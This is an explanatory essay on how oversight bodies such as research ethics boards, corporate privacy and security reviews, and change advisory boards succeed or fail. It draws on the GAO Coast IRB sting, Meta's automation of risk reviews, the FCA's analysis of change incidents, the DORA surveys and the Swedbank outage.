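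The investigators sent the protocol to three independent boards. Two sent back so many questions that the investigators, who had no medical expertise, gave up. One of these boards asked for the results of the animal tests mentioned in the protocol, and a member of the other called the study the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board". The third board, Coast, judged the gel "probably very safe" and approved the study by seven votes to none. It did ask the investigators to rewrite the consent form at a fifth-grade reading level, which they did using medical information from the internet.

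*Institutional Review Boards That Oversee Experimental Human Testing for Profit* (2012), the transcript of a House Committee on Energy and Commerce hearing on the test, shows how seven people missed the problem. The board's chair said she had not read the full protocol and had relied on the doctor who reviewed it. The doctor had asked whether the FDA had really cleared the gel but added that the answer would not affect his recommendation, and nobody checked. Five months later, after Congress asked for the file, Coast's staff needed only four or five hours to discover that the study was a sham.

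The test shows that a board could approve a dangerous study unanimously, but not how many boards would. Even if GAO had picked the three boards at random, one failure in three would be consistent with a true failure rate anywhere from about 1% to 91% (the 95% confidence interval). GAO actually chose boards with light paperwork requirements, which may have made failure more likely. However, none of the three noticed the forged licence.

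People in the field disagreed about whether Coast's mistake was an isolated case. In Relias Media's *IRB seals fate by approving fake protocol in federal sting*, the head of another independent board, which was taking over some of Coast's studies, blamed "one bad apple". Marjorie Speers, who ran an accreditation body for research institutions, thought some hospital and university boards could have made the same mistake. Both had a commercial or professional interest in their answer.

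An FDA official told the hearing that patients had a second protection, since a device this risky would also need the agency's approval before a trial. But the company would have had to ask for that approval. Coast's minutes show that the board took the false claim of FDA clearance as evidence that it need not assess the risk further, so each check could become a reason for skipping the other.

GAO also tested the government's paperwork by setting up a fake review board whose president was a three-legged dog named Trooper. HHS registered the board, and a real company sent it a protocol for trials involving invasive surgery. The company's research coordinator said the low price and quick turnaround had attracted it. HHS also accepted the fake board as the reviewer for the fake device company. Three federal employees handled about 600 registrations and applications a month and did not check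 whether the contents were true. One of the boards that refused the gel said the device company's federal approval number had made the company look credible.

FDA's *Questions and Answers on Coast IRB April 14, 2009 Warning Letter* (2009) lists Coast's failures, which included not determining whether the risks were reasonable. Coast agreed not to review new FDA-regulated studies or allow new subjects into those it already oversaw. It had about 300 active studies at the time, and the FDA had no specific knowledge that any of them lacked adequate protection. Coast called the GAO test illegal and unnecessary, and soon closed. Pink Sheet's *IRB Quality Concerns Take Center Stage After FDA Clamps Down On Coast* links to a report, from about three and a half years after the GAO test, that the FDA had warned another board, Essex IRB, for approving a fictitious trial.

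### Shopping for a board

At the hearing, a congressman counted 356 protocols in Coast's records, all approved, with one dissent in 2,492 votes. Coast's chief executive said the list was incomplete. Coast also marketed its speed. It sent out coupons for a free first review, worth $1,300, and told customers they could compare its service with another board's at the same time.

In *IRB shopping*, a sponsor takes a protocol to several boards until one approves it. This is a form of evasion in which every step leaves proper paperwork. Suppose each board has a 20% chance of wrongly approving a particular dangerous study, and the boards err independently. The sponsor's chance of getting approval rises from 20% with one board to 49% with three and 67% with five.

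In 2002 the FDA considered making researchers disclose earlier reviews to the next board. It dropped the idea in 2006, having found little evidence that board shopping was a problem. Its official told the hearing that sponsors may have honest reasons to approach several boards, such as starting sooner, and that one board can't easily judge whether another's refusal was justified. These are fair reasons not to treat an earlier refusal as decisive, but weaker reasons not to tell the next board about it. Without disclosure, the FDA also had little chance of finding out how common shopping was.

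### Nobody knows how well the boards work

By 2023 there were about 2,300 boards, run by about 1,800 organisations. HHS's Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP) told GAO that it aimed for three or four routine inspections a year. The boards it oversees belong to 1,641 organisations, so at four a year it would take about 410 years to visit every organisation. The FDA did far more inspections, averaging 133 a year between 2010 and 2021.

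Inspections check whether boards follow the rules. In its letters to boards, the FDA most often cited inadequate minutes and missing written procedures. A board could fix both without getting better at spotting a dangerous study. The boards' own performance data have the same weakness. Nine of the 11 boards that GAO questioned collected such data, but mostly on volume, speed, customer satisfaction and compliance.

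Researchers have done little better at measuring how well boards protect people. Christine Grady, a bioethicist at the National Institutes of Health, reviewed studies of these boards with Lura Abbott in 2011. In CenterWatch's *NIH official sees need to evaluate effectiveness of IRBs*, she says that none of the 45 studies they found had tried to measure the boards' effectiveness. *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research Relating to Quality and Effectiveness* (Nicholls and colleagues, 2015) covers 198 articles, and the largest group, 53%, dealt with how committees were set up and run. *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research on Research Ethics Board Membership* (Tumilty, Young and colleagues, 2025) covers research on who sits on boards and what expertise they have. Membership bears on whether a board can catch faults, but researchers still need to find out whether boards do catch them.

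GAO gave good reasons why measurement is hard. Serious harm is only partly in a board's control, since sponsors, institutions and researchers all affect what happens to participants. GAO suggested substitutes, including mock protocols like its own gel and audits of meetings by members of other boards, but few people have studied them. HHS agreed to consider the options and took advice from an expert committee in 2023, and a public panel discussed four approaches in October 2024. HHS has adopted no new approach, but GAO now lists the recommendation as "Closed – Implemented" because it had asked the department to examine approaches and adopt them "as appropriate".

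### What researchers do about the boards

The best-known account of why researchers might deceive a board is Patricia Keith-Spiegel and Gerald Koocher's *The IRB Paradox* (2005). They argued that a board that treats people unfairly, out of excessive zeal to protect participants, may push some researchers into deceit that it will rarely detect. *The Ethics Police?*, a 2011 study of how board members see their own power, repeats the point that researchers who feel unfairly treated may feel justified in avoiding the rules. This explanation is plausible and matches the role of perceived fairness in other kinds of review, but Keith-Spiegel and Koocher did not count how many researchers deceive their boards.

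The nearest measurement is from *Scientists behaving badly* (Martinson, Anderson and de Vries, 2005), which surveyed 3,247 American scientists. Of these, 7.6% said they had circumvented what they considered minor aspects of the rules on human subjects in the previous three years, and 0.3% said they had ignored major ones. The true figures may be higher, since some scientists may not have admitted what they did. If many of those surveyed never worked with people, the share among those who did would be higher too. The survey did not ask whether they had misled a board. A later analysis by the same group found that scientists who felt unfairly treated were more likely to report misbehaviour. But it concerned their treatment in science generally, and people who bend rules may also be readier to call the rules unfair.

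Most researchers don't seem to want to abolish the boards. *Burdens on Research Imposed by Institutional Review Boards* (Silberman and Kahn, 2011) describes strong support for review among many researchers, along with complaints about burdens that don't make participants safer. Silberman and Kahn found that review was likely to be burdensome in only one case, when a study ran at several sites and each site's board reviewed it. Since 2020, federally funded studies of this kind in the United States have had to use a single board. This removes duplicate work, but institutions must now trust a distant board without any good way of checking its quality.

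### Outside the board's reach

A researcher can follow the rules and still run an experiment that no board reviewed. The main federal rules, the Common Rule, cover research that federal agencies conduct or support. The FDA has its own rules for drugs and devices. A company that runs an experiment on its website with its own money usually falls under neither.

In January 2012, Facebook altered the news feeds of 689,003 users for a week, showing some fewer cheerful posts and others fewer gloomy ones, to see whether the users' own posts would change. The users' posts changed very slightly. Kramer, who worked at Facebook, published the results in 2014 with Guillory and Hancock, who were connected with Cornell University. Facebook had collected the data before Cornell's board considered the matter. Cornell said its board had not needed to review the study because Facebook had conducted it independently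 and Hancock had seen only results, never data about identifiable people. The journal's editors later published a statement of concern that the users may not have had a proper chance to consent or opt out.

Cornell may well have applied its rules correctly, but the published article credits all three authors with designing the experiment. The requirement for review depended on who had handled people's data, regardless of who had planned what would happen to those people. A collaboration could therefore, intentionally or not, divide the work in a way that left no part of it for a board to review, and the users would go without independent protection.

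The University of Zurich had a different problem, because its committee did see the study. Researchers there wanted to test whether AI could change the minds of people on a section of Reddit where users invite others to argue with them. In April 2024, a faculty ethics committee told them the study was exceptionally challenging and advised them to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules.

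Between November 2024 and March 2025, the researchers posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments without telling the users, although the forum's rules forbade undisclosed AI content. Some were written in the voices of invented people, including a rape victim and a trauma counsellor. The researchers told the moderators only afterwards, and argued that asking for consent would have made the experiment unrealistic. The university said that its committee's assessments were legally non-binding recommendations and that researchers were responsible for their own projects. After the moderators complained and the story became public, the researchers decided not to publish, and the university said its committee would review such studies more strictly.

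The committee had identified two of the main objections that users later raised, deception and the breach of the forum's rules, months before the first comment appeared, so stricter review alone would not have solved the problem. The committee needed the power to block the study, or at least a rule requiring researchers who reject its advice to tell someone who could stop them.

### Mission creep and the studies nobody sees

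One response to such cases is to bring more research under review. Critics say that boards already review too much. Gunsalus and colleagues called the problem *mission creep* in a 2006 article in *Science*, arguing that paperwork and the oversight of low-risk work were endangering the system. That same year, *Research on Human Subjects*, a report by the American Association of University Professors, objected to applying the federal rules to methods that present no serious risk of harm, and treated this as a threat to academic freedom. Boards may also expand their role within a single study. The panels that Lidz and colleagues recorded often asked for changes to research design, which *Reimagining Human Research Protections for 21st Century Science* considers outside boards' usual job. But a study too poorly designed to teach anyone anything puts people at risk for no benefit, so some questions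 about design belong in the review.

The government accepted part of the criticism. Changes to the Common Rule, all in force by 2020, exempted more types of research and ended yearly review for many minimal-risk studies. This should give boards more time to review dangerous studies, provided they use it that way and researchers don't describe risky studies as exempt.

Defenders of the boards reply that critics see the forms and delays but not the bad studies that researchers never propose because they expect a board to refuse them. This deterrence could be the most valuable thing a board does, and the evidence above neither measures it nor rules it out. The revised rules offer a possible test, much like the change in American merger law did. If boards had been deterring harmful studies, complaints from participants should have risen among the newly exempt types of research compared with the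 types that boards still review. But the government exempted those types because they seemed safe, so even a careful comparison could provide little evidence about whether boards deter dangerous medical trials.

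## What happens to security and privacy review inside companies?

Security and privacy reviewers at a large technology company have to keep up with products that change every day, whereas an ethics board reviews a study before it begins and perhaps once a year afterwards. Meta conducts tens of thousands of risk and compliance reviews a year, according to Michel Protti, its chief compliance and privacy officer for product, in *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review* (2026).

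### From the intake form to the sign-off

Companies arrange these reviews differently, but the main steps are similar. For example, a messaging company might want to let users upload their phone's address book so the app can suggest friends. The team describes on an intake form what it is building, which data the feature uses and who will be able to see that data. The answers produce a risk rating, which determines how closely anyone looks at the project.

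If the rating is high, reviewers do a *threat analysis*. They trace where the data go and ask at each point what an attacker, a careless employee or an ordinary user could do with them. In this case they would notice that address books include people who never signed up for the app. They might also see that someone could upload millions of invented phone numbers to find out which ones belong to users. The reviewers then require fixes, such as a cap on uploads. The team either makes the fixes and gets a sign-off, or asks for an exception to launch without them.

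The rating is the easiest step to weaken, because a low one can prevent the threat analysis. If the form asks whether the feature collects a new type of data, the team can truthfully answer no, since the app already stores phone numbers. The new risk comes from what people can do with the numbers, which the form doesn't cover. The feature then gets a low rating and can skip the analysis, much as Nokia's "no impact" rating kept the Optus upgrade out of the company's engineering review.

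Late submission also weakens the analysis because changes take longer once a feature is built. Suppose a cap on uploads takes a week to add while the team is still designing a feature, but six weeks once it has built everything else. Reviewers who ask for the cap a few days before launch are asking for a six-week delay, so the team will probably get an exception or a fix that doesn't change the design, such as another paragraph in the privacy notice. Teams may submit late without trying to hide anything, since they often can't answer the form's questions until they have decided what to build.

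### When nobody knows the right answer

A team can also fill in the form honestly and get it wrong if the company has lost track of its own data. Peiter Zatko, Twitter's head of security until the company dismissed him in January 2022, said this had happened there. That July, he sent a disclosure to three government agencies. He alleged, among other things, that engineers built and tested software directly on the live service because Twitter had no separate test environment.

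In September 2022, Zatko testified at the Senate Judiciary Committee's hearing *Data Security at Risk*. He said Twitter's engineers understood well what data they were collecting, why users had provided it and when to delete it only about 20% of the time. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that this figure came from a survey by Twitter's engineers. If the figure is accurate, engineers would often have had to guess when a privacy reviewer asked which data a feature would use.

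In a statement published by CNN (2022), Twitter called the disclosure "a false narrative" full of inaccuracies. In a more specific reply, carried by the Californian news station KION, it said employees could change the live product only after their code had met certain record-keeping and review requirements. Code can meet such requirements without anyone examining it closely, so Twitter and Zatko could both have been telling the truth. Settling the matter would require knowing what share of releases went through review and what the reviewers found. Carpenter (2022), in *Why Twitter executives shouldn't sweat a whistleblower's Senate testimony too much*, cautioned that much of Zatko's evidence was secondhand or lacked public support. The survey is stronger than most of that evidence, but it covers what engineers knew about data, not how well anyone reviewed their code.

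### Exceptions that never expire

Security exceptions usually make sense when managers grant them, but the risk builds up when they stay open. If a company grants 40 exceptions a year and closes 10, it will have 150 open after five years. If each one independently gives attackers a 2% chance of getting in each year, the chance of at least one break-in that year is about 95%. If every exception expired after a year and none were renewed, only 40 would be open at once and the chance would be about 55%. The managers who approve exceptions are unlikely to notice the difference, because each sees only a single request with a 2% risk.

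Companies seldom publish how many exceptions they have open, but a break-in at Microsoft shows what can happen when a temporary measure has no end date. In 2023 hackers working for the Chinese government got into email accounts at 22 organisations, TechTarget reports. They used a stolen Microsoft signing key to forge the tokens that prove a user has logged in. They took about 60,000 emails from the US State Department alone, according to Urgent Communications' *Microsoft Exchange state-linked hack entirely preventable, cyber review board finds*.

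In 2024, the US Cyber Safety Review Board, a government panel that investigated major cyberattacks, concluded that the 2023 Microsoft Exchange hack was preventable, that Microsoft had made a "cascade" of avoidable errors and that its security culture was inadequate (quoted in Schneier, 2024, *US Cyber Safety Review Board on the 2023 Microsoft Exchange Hack*). According to the board's report, the stolen key dated from 2016 and Microsoft had meant to retire it in 2021. But Microsoft replaced such keys by hand, and it stopped doing so that year after a replacement caused a major outage. Stopping for a few weeks to find a safer method would have been sensible, but two years later Microsoft's systems still accepted the old key. The pause had the same effect as an exception that nobody had to renew, whether or not anyone recorded it as one.

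### Employees who make their own rules

A fix can also pass review and then fail because people can't do their jobs with it in place. Kirlappos and colleagues found many examples in their work on shadow security, first presented in 2014, for which they interviewed 118 employees of one multinational company in the United States and Britain. Most had junior or lower management jobs, in departments ranging from network maintenance to finance. The company's head of information security used an email newsletter to encourage staff to volunteer, and the researchers scheduled the first 120 who replied. Interviews lasted about 50 minutes, and participants received the equivalent of $40.

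All 118 employees knew that the information they handled was important, and 108 said they actively protected it. But 53 had found security measures blocking their work, and 43 said they had resorted to practices outside the rules. When a filter blocked an outside document, for instance, one employee would ask the sender to disguise it as a different type of file. Thirteen people mentioned colleagues sharing accounts because new ones took so long to set up. One newcomer had waited about four months for access, by which time he was about to leave.

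The employees' own arrangements, which the researchers call *shadow security*, were often makeshift. One man had no encrypted memory stick, so he copied files to an ordinary one and deleted them afterwards. Thirty-seven people wrote down passwords for accounts they rarely used and took some care to protect the paper. Such measures may be better than nothing, but they can give false confidence, since deleting a file from a memory stick doesn't reliably destroy it.

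Managers contributed to these habits. Twenty-nine employees said their managers decided who could see which data, yet the three managers in the study said they had received no security training. One participant described the resulting rules as "not policy, my own best practice". Some employees reported problems through official channels, but eight said nothing changed as a result. A security team that waits for complaints could therefore conclude that its rules are working when employees have merely stopped reporting problems. Kirlappos and colleagues recommend measuring how a security control affects people's work after it comes into force, and involving those people in designing it.

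The volunteers may have cared more about security than their colleagues did, so 108 out of 118 probably makes the company as a whole look better than it was. The counts of workarounds are more likely to be too low than too high, because the researchers did not encourage people to admit to breaking rules. The study covered a single company, so it is better evidence of how workarounds arise than of how common they are elsewhere.

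### Do privacy officers change products?

The rules in that company often required more than employees could manage. Privacy forms may instead require too little. Ari Ezra Waldman, a sociologist and legal scholar, studied privacy work in technology companies for his book *Industry Unbound* (2021). He conducted 125 interviews over four years and sat in on product design meetings, according to a review in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship. He embedded himself in three companies, which he doesn't name, according to ZDNET's review.

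The *Introduction* to Waldman's book (2021) examines why privacy laws and corporate promises have multiplied with so little effect on the design of new technology. He argues that companies run "coercive bureaucracies", whose procedures steer employees towards ideas of privacy that suit the company. For example, Europe's main privacy law requires companies to assess the impact of risky uses of personal data. Waldman told TeachPrivacy, a privacy-training company's blog, that he had seen these assessments "become little more than check box forms" inside technology companies.

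A review form can take the place of judgment. Suppose a team wants to launch a feature that uploads users' address books, and the form asks whether users consent to the upload and whether the company encrypts the data. The team can truthfully answer yes to both, but neither question covers the people listed in the address books, who never consented. A privacy officer who raises this is asking for something the form doesn't require, and has to explain why the launch should wait when the form is complete.

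Bamberger and Mulligan's *Privacy on the Books and on the Ground* gave an earlier, more favourable account of corporate privacy work. They interviewed chief privacy officers whom others in the field had named as leaders. Their research grew to almost 100 interviews in five countries, including some with regulators, as they describe in *The Modern Privacy Function*. They also told TeachPrivacy that they had spoken to engineers at the privacy officers' firms.

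Privacy officers had the most power in Germany and the United States. According to the publisher's summary of *Privacy on the Ground* (2024), the paperback of Bamberger and Mulligan's book on this research, these countries had more ambiguous regulation and the strongest privacy management. Companies in France and Spain, which had more detailed rules, leaned towards compliance processes. Waldman also argues that a law built around procedures leads to paperwork, so the two accounts partly agree.

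The two accounts conflict over how well privacy officers do in American companies, probably in part because they draw on different people. One is based on officers with a reputation as leaders, who are likely to run better departments than most and to describe them favorably. Waldman observed some product design meetings, but only at a few unnamed firms, so outsiders can't check how typical they are. Both accounts could be true of the same company if its chief privacy officer influences strategy while its engineers encounter privacy mainly as a form to fill in. Interviews can't establish how often reviews become ineffective. That would require comparing the designs of a sample of products before and after review.

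### Meta automates most of its reviews

Meta has legal reasons to keep a privacy review. In 2019 it paid $5 billion to settle a case with the Federal Trade Commission, and the settlement requires independent audits every other year until 2039, according to Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams*. Until recently, people did almost all of the reviewing, and Meta could not release a product update without their approval.

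*Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy* (Allyn and Bond, 2025), an NPR report from May 2025 based on internal documents, described Meta's plan to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments. In most cases, a product team would fill in a questionnaire and receive an "instant decision" from an AI system, listing the risks and the requirements for addressing them. The team would then verify that it had met those requirements before launch. Human review would no longer be the default, though people would still review some projects, such as those with new kinds of risk. According to the documents, Meta was considering automating even reviews of AI safety and risks to young people.

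Under this plan, the submitting team describes the work, helps decide whether a person reviews it, and confirms its own fixes. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told NPR that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and that the company judges them partly on how fast they launch. He said some earlier self-assessments had become "box-checking exercises that miss significant risks". Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions, kept human expertise for "novel and complex issues", and audited the automated decisions that no person had assessed. Fortune (2025) reported a similar statement the following week.

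Companies have good reason to automate some security and privacy reviews. Software applies the same checks to the thousandth file as to the first, and instant decisions remove most of the delay that gives teams a reason to avoid review. But instant decisions can also help teams quickly learn which project descriptions get a low risk rating.

Much therefore depends on how many decisions the audits cover. Suppose an automated system makes 27,000 decisions a year and wrongly approves a harmful feature in 0.5% of them, or 135 cases. If auditors recheck a random 1% of decisions and recognise every error they see, they still have about a 26% chance of finding none. If they recheck 5%, that chance falls to about 0.1%. Allyn and Bond do not report how many decisions Meta audits.

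In October 2025 Meta cut jobs in its risk organisation. *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs* (Shibu, 2025) quotes a memo in which Protti told staff that automation had delivered "more accurate and reliable compliance outcomes" and that some areas needed fewer people. Radical Compliance puts the cuts at more than 100 and doubts that AI was the main cause, because the public parts of the memo mention automated processes but not AI.

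By March 2026 Protti was describing AI as the core of the programme. He writes that AI does a first pass in most cases, while experts check its accuracy and concentrate on the hardest cases. The system also looks for problems while engineers are still writing code, which could help with late submission. It fills in some of the documentation too, though the benefit of that is less certain. Experts used to spend hours on intake forms, and much of that time was probably wasted, but answering the questions may also have been the only time a team had to think about who could misuse its product. Protti says that outcomes have improved but gives no figures for risks caught or missed, so outsiders can't tell whether Meta or Krieger was right.

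### Making the fault impossible

Reviewers spend much of their time looking for the same few mistakes, and a company can sometimes remove a mistake from everyone's work at once. For example, websites often display text that users have typed. If an attacker types computer code instead and the page runs it, the attacker may be able to take over other people's accounts. The company could give its engineers a library (ready-made software) that always treats what users type as text, not code, and block any page that doesn't use it. Engineers call this a *safe default*. Reviewers then need to check only the pages that can't use the library, rather than every new page.

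*PrivacyLib* (Nagabhairava, Roth and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar approach to privacy at Meta, a shared library that runs wherever software requests data from hundreds of the company's systems. Some of its modules only record each request, while others can block it, for instance when a program tries to use data for a purpose that Meta's rules don't allow. Engineers previously had to build each new privacy rule into every system separately, which could take months. Now they connect a system once and add later rules as modules. On the routes it supports, the library also links requests from Meta's internal AI agents to the session they came from, because people may not know in advance which data an agent will request.

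This protection doesn't depend on what a team wrote on its intake form, so it could catch a misuse of data that the team had forgotten or never understood. PrivacyLib performs billions of checks a second, but Nagabhairava and colleagues don't say how many violations it has blocked or whether privacy faults have become rarer. The library can enforce only rules about access to data. It could stop the messaging app from using phone numbers for advertising, but it couldn't determine whether suggesting friends would put someone in touch with a violent former partner.

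Google has published figures on a safe default in Android, its phone software. Many serious security holes are memory-safety faults, in which a program reads or changes a part of the computer's memory that it shouldn't. Google began writing more of its new Android code in languages that prevent most of these faults, such as Rust, and left most of the old code alone. *Eliminating Memory Safety Vulnerabilities at the Source* (2024) reports that memory-safety faults fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024. Their number fell too, so their share didn't shrink only because other faults became more common. Google had no version of Android without the change to compare with, and other security work probably helped, but the fall is large and in the kind of fault that these languages prevent.

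Rust also lets programmers bypass its protections, which they sometimes have good reason to do, but they must mark that code with the word "unsafe". Reviewers can then find all of it with a text search, without relying on anyone's risk rating. If the word starts to appear everywhere, the company should find out why before forbidding it. The default may not work for its programmers, just as requiring encrypted memory sticks did not work for an employee who had never received one.

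## Does approval by a change board make software releases safer?

A safe default keeps some faults out of the code, but somebody still has to decide when a change can go live. In many large companies, a change advisory board (CAB) decides.

### What the board sees

Companies usually sort changes by type before deciding who must approve them. *Standard* changes are routine, such as adding storage to a server, and the board approves the whole type in advance. *Major* changes are high-risk or high-impact (Moyle, Traill and Tyndall, 2021, *Implementing Technology Change Successes and Pitfalls in Financial Services*) and usually go to the board one at a time. *Emergency* changes fix something that can't wait for the next meeting, so a few people approve them quickly or the board reviews them afterwards.

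The next meeting may be two weeks away, but boards don't have to wait for it. Under ITIL, a widely used set of guidelines for running IT services, they can also approve changes electronically and decide in advance which members must approve each type of change, according to Continuous Delivery (2010), a website about releasing software often.

Change board members mostly read a description of the change, not the code. At Swedbank, Sweden's largest bank by number of customers, the change board must consider what would happen if a change failed, whether online and mobile banking would suffer, and what the bank has done to reduce the risk. It must also consider whether the timing is suitable, for instance whether the change falls when people are paid. *Remark and administrative fine* (2023), a decision by the Swedish financial regulator Finansinspektionen, describes these duties. The decision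 concerns a change that never went to the change board.

Programmers have other ways to check a change. In peer review, another programmer reads the new code, usually before it is added to the main version of the program. Automated tests run the program and check whether it does what it should.

| Check | What it examines | When | A fault it might catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review | The changed lines of code | While the team is building the change | A formula that rounds interest the wrong way |
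| Automated tests | The program as it runs | Each time the code changes | A payment page that no longer loads |
| Change board | A description of the change and its risks | Shortly before release | Two teams upgrading linked systems on the same night |

Peer reviewers often belong to the submitting team, and then their review isn't internal review in the strict sense. Teammates understand the code better than a board does, but they share the team's deadline and often its assumptions. The three people who approved the faulty Optus procedure were peer reviewers.

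### A million changes at British financial firms

In 2021 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in Britain, published an analysis of more than a million changes that a sample of firms had made to their live systems in 2019. Out-Law's *New FCA report highlights technology change risk to consumers* gives the main figures. About 1.6% of changes caused an incident. The rate was 3.8% for major changes and 1.5% for emergency changes. (The overall rate corresponds to 13,767 incidents, which implies about 860,000 changes, so the FCA evidently left some of the million out of this calculation.)

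These rates are low, but changes still caused 24% of the incidents that firms classed as high severity, according to Simmons & Simmons' *FCA publishes multi-firm review on implementing technology change* (2021).

Change advisory boards (CABs) approved over 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and at some firms the board rejected none all year. The FCA said this "raises questions over the effectiveness of CABs as an assurance mechanism". Johnston (2021) quotes this passage in *What the FCA found when analyzing 1 million production changes* and goes further, calling the boards "risk theatre", but he was writing for Kosli, which sells software that automates change approval.

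A 90% approval rate proves little, since most changes are harmless. The boards that refused nothing are harder to defend. King reports in *Major tech changes more likely to cause incidents* that firms made an average of 35,000 changes each, which suggests a sample of about 30 firms. The 2,600 incidents from major changes imply about 68,000 such changes. That is more than 2,000 major changes per firm and nearly 90 resulting incidents. If a board at an average firm saw every major change and refused none, it approved all the changes behind those incidents. It would also have had about 45 major changes to consider each week, which leaves less than three minutes for each in a two-hour weekly meeting.

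The FCA suggested that boards may act more as "flight control" than as assurance. In that role, a board would keep changes from interfering with each other rather than check each one for faults. For example, it may notice that two changes clash and move one to another night. This could prevent harm, but the board's records would still show two approvals. Moyle and colleagues note that the FCA found dependence on other projects to be the most consistent threat to a successful change.

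Scheduling becomes a problem when managers mistake it for a check on whether the change will work. Most firms told the FCA they were confident that they could assess and approve major changes. Osborne Clarke's *FCA publishes analysis of risks and impact of new technology* (2021) suggests that they may have overrated themselves, because the FCA's other findings don't support that confidence. A team that expects the board to find faults may test less, while the board assumes that the team has already tested.

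### Why emergency changes don't make the case for skipping review

HSF Kramer's *FCA publishes technology change management review* (2021) reports that emergency changes, which may skip the usual checks, caused incidents slightly less often than changes overall. The FCA wasn't sure why, but one possibility it raised was that staff are more alert to risk in an emergency. An engineer restoring a broken payment system at 3 a.m. will probably watch closely to see whether the fix works, and may have an expert on the phone. Participants in the FCA's workshops stressed expert review for these changes, so a change that skips the board may still have been reviewed.

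The FCA also mentioned that an incident may already be open when an emergency change is deployed. If the change makes things worse, staff may well record the damage under the existing incident instead of opening a new one, which would make emergency changes look safer than they are.

Emergency changes are also a different kind of work. Many probably undo a recent change or restart something that used to work, which is easier than moving customers to a new system. The difference between their 1.5% and the 3.8% for major changes is therefore weak evidence about the effect of approval.

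Firms also differ from the average. Investment Executive's *Digital glitches get stitches* quotes the FCA's finding that firms with less old technology made a smaller share of their changes as emergencies and were more likely to succeed with them. The 1.5% may therefore not apply to a bank that runs on old systems.

### What the DORA surveys found

The best-known evidence against change boards is in *Accelerate*, by Forsgren, Humble and Kim (2018). Between 2014 and 2017 they collected over 23,000 survey responses from more than 2,000 organisations. They sent invitations through mailing lists and social media and asked readers to pass them on. They mainly sought people who knew about DevOps, an approach in which the people who write software work closely with those who run it. Respondents answered most questions on a scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree".

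Forsgren and colleagues found that organisations requiring approval from outside the team took longer to get finished code into use, released less often and recovered more slowly from failures. Outside approval did not correlate with the *change failure rate*, the share of changes that go wrong. They concluded that outside approval was "worse than having no change approval process at all". However, simply having a change board did not predict performance. Both findings can be true because a company can have a board and send it only a few changes.

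Their research programme, DORA, which Google bought in 2018, returned to the question in *State of DevOps 2019* (2019). Respondents whose organisations required formal outside approval for significant changes were 2.6 times more likely to be low performers, and DORA again found no evidence that such approval was associated with fewer failures. Respondents who clearly understood how to get a change approved were 1.8 times more likely to be in the top group, so some organisations might benefit just from explaining their existing process.

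Part of the 2.6 figure follows almost by definition, because DORA's measure of performance includes how quickly and how often teams release software. A board that takes two weeks to approve a change adds two weeks to the delivery time, whether or not the wait is worthwhile. A board's supporters would accept some delay in return for fewer failures, so the failure rate is the result that matters.

According to DORA, approval might fail to reduce the failure rate because teams that have to wait for a board save up their work and release it in large batches, which are riskier. The survey data supported this explanation. However, the failure rate exaggerates the effect of batching. Suppose a team makes 20 small changes, each with a 1% chance of containing a fault. A single release of all 20 has an 18% chance of containing at least one fault, compared with 1% for each separate release, although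 the expected number of faults is the same. Large batches do real harm when changes interfere with each other, or when engineers have to search through 20 changes to find the one that broke the system. A comparison of failure rates doesn't separate this harm from the effect of counting many changes as one release. The same caution applies to the FCA's finding that firms with smaller, more frequent releases had a higher success rate.

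If boards cause larger batches and larger batches fail more often, outside approval should be associated with more failures, unless something offsets the effect. Boards may catch some faults while the delays they cause introduce others. Organisations with fragile systems may also be more likely to set up boards, in which case an equal failure rate could mean that the boards are preventing failures. A correlation of zero is consistent with either explanation.

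The earlier evidence isn't entirely clear either. In its 2019 report, DORA says previous research found that heavyweight approval was "negatively correlated with change failure rates", which would normally mean fewer failures. But in the next paragraph DORA cites the same research to say there is a lack of evidence that approval reduces failures, so the first statement is probably a mistake.

The programmer Martin Fowler admires *Accelerate*, but he warns in his foreword that surveys capture subjective perceptions and that he doesn't know how well the sample reflects the industry. He wanted other teams to confirm the results by different methods, and he was especially wary of the results because they supported what he already advocated. Many respondents probably shared his views, since the researchers recruited people familiar with DevOps, and followers of DevOps tend to dislike change boards.

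A different bias could have made the gap look smaller. Toby Weston, an engineer who helped run DORA's survey at Deutsche Bank, warns in Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking* that experienced teams may judge themselves more harshly than inexperienced ones. If experienced teams are also less likely to need outside approval, their answers would have understated their advantage.

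*The New Change Management*, a report by the research company Forrester, reaches a more moderate conclusion from its own survey data. Effective change management correlated strongly with systems being available when people needed them, but sending every change to a board, regardless of risk, had no correlation with availability, business results or failure rates. The first result may be partly circular, because people whose systems rarely fail are more likely to call their change management effective. Forrester's distinction between managing changes and sending them all to a board is still useful, because *Accelerate* concerns who approves changes and doesn't show that companies can do without a process for managing them. The FCA likewise found fewer incidents from changes at firms whose governance arrangements had been in place for more than a year.

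A company could test its own board more directly. After excluding the most dangerous changes, it could send a random half of the remaining major changes to the board and let the other half go ahead after peer review and testing. If 3.8% of changes normally cause incidents, about 1,200 changes in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting that one route halved the incident rate. The average firm in the FCA's sample made roughly that many major changes in a year. A smaller benefit would take longer to detect, and a rare disaster might not occur during the test.

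Some of the paperwork is hard to defend even without experimental evidence against it. Gus Paul of Morgan Stanley describes an engineer at the bank who needed a change ticket, three other tickets and 81 steps to get the paperwork for one line of code created and approved. Such a process gives teams a strong reason to try to bypass it.

### Two changes that took a lighter route

On 28 April 2022, Swedbank changed one of its most critical systems to comply with new European Union sanctions. An employee set some of the parameters wrongly. The error stopped about 1.7 million deposits, and nearly 960,000 customers saw incorrect balances, as if money had gone missing. About 160,000 could not make payments. Correcting the first error caused others, including cash deposits that appeared twice in customers' accounts, and the bank took until 4 May to fix the technical faults.

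The bank's rules required the board to assess the change, but nobody submitted it. The staff involved also skipped the risk assessment, the recovery plan, and the formal request and approval. They didn't tell the system's supplier either, although it had earlier expressed at least some uncertainty about the change.

A board might not have noticed the wrong parameter, but it would have had to ask about the timing and how the bank would recover. The change went in just when most Swedes receive their salaries and pay their bills. Swedbank said that skipping the process probably slowed its analysis of the fault and made the damage worse.

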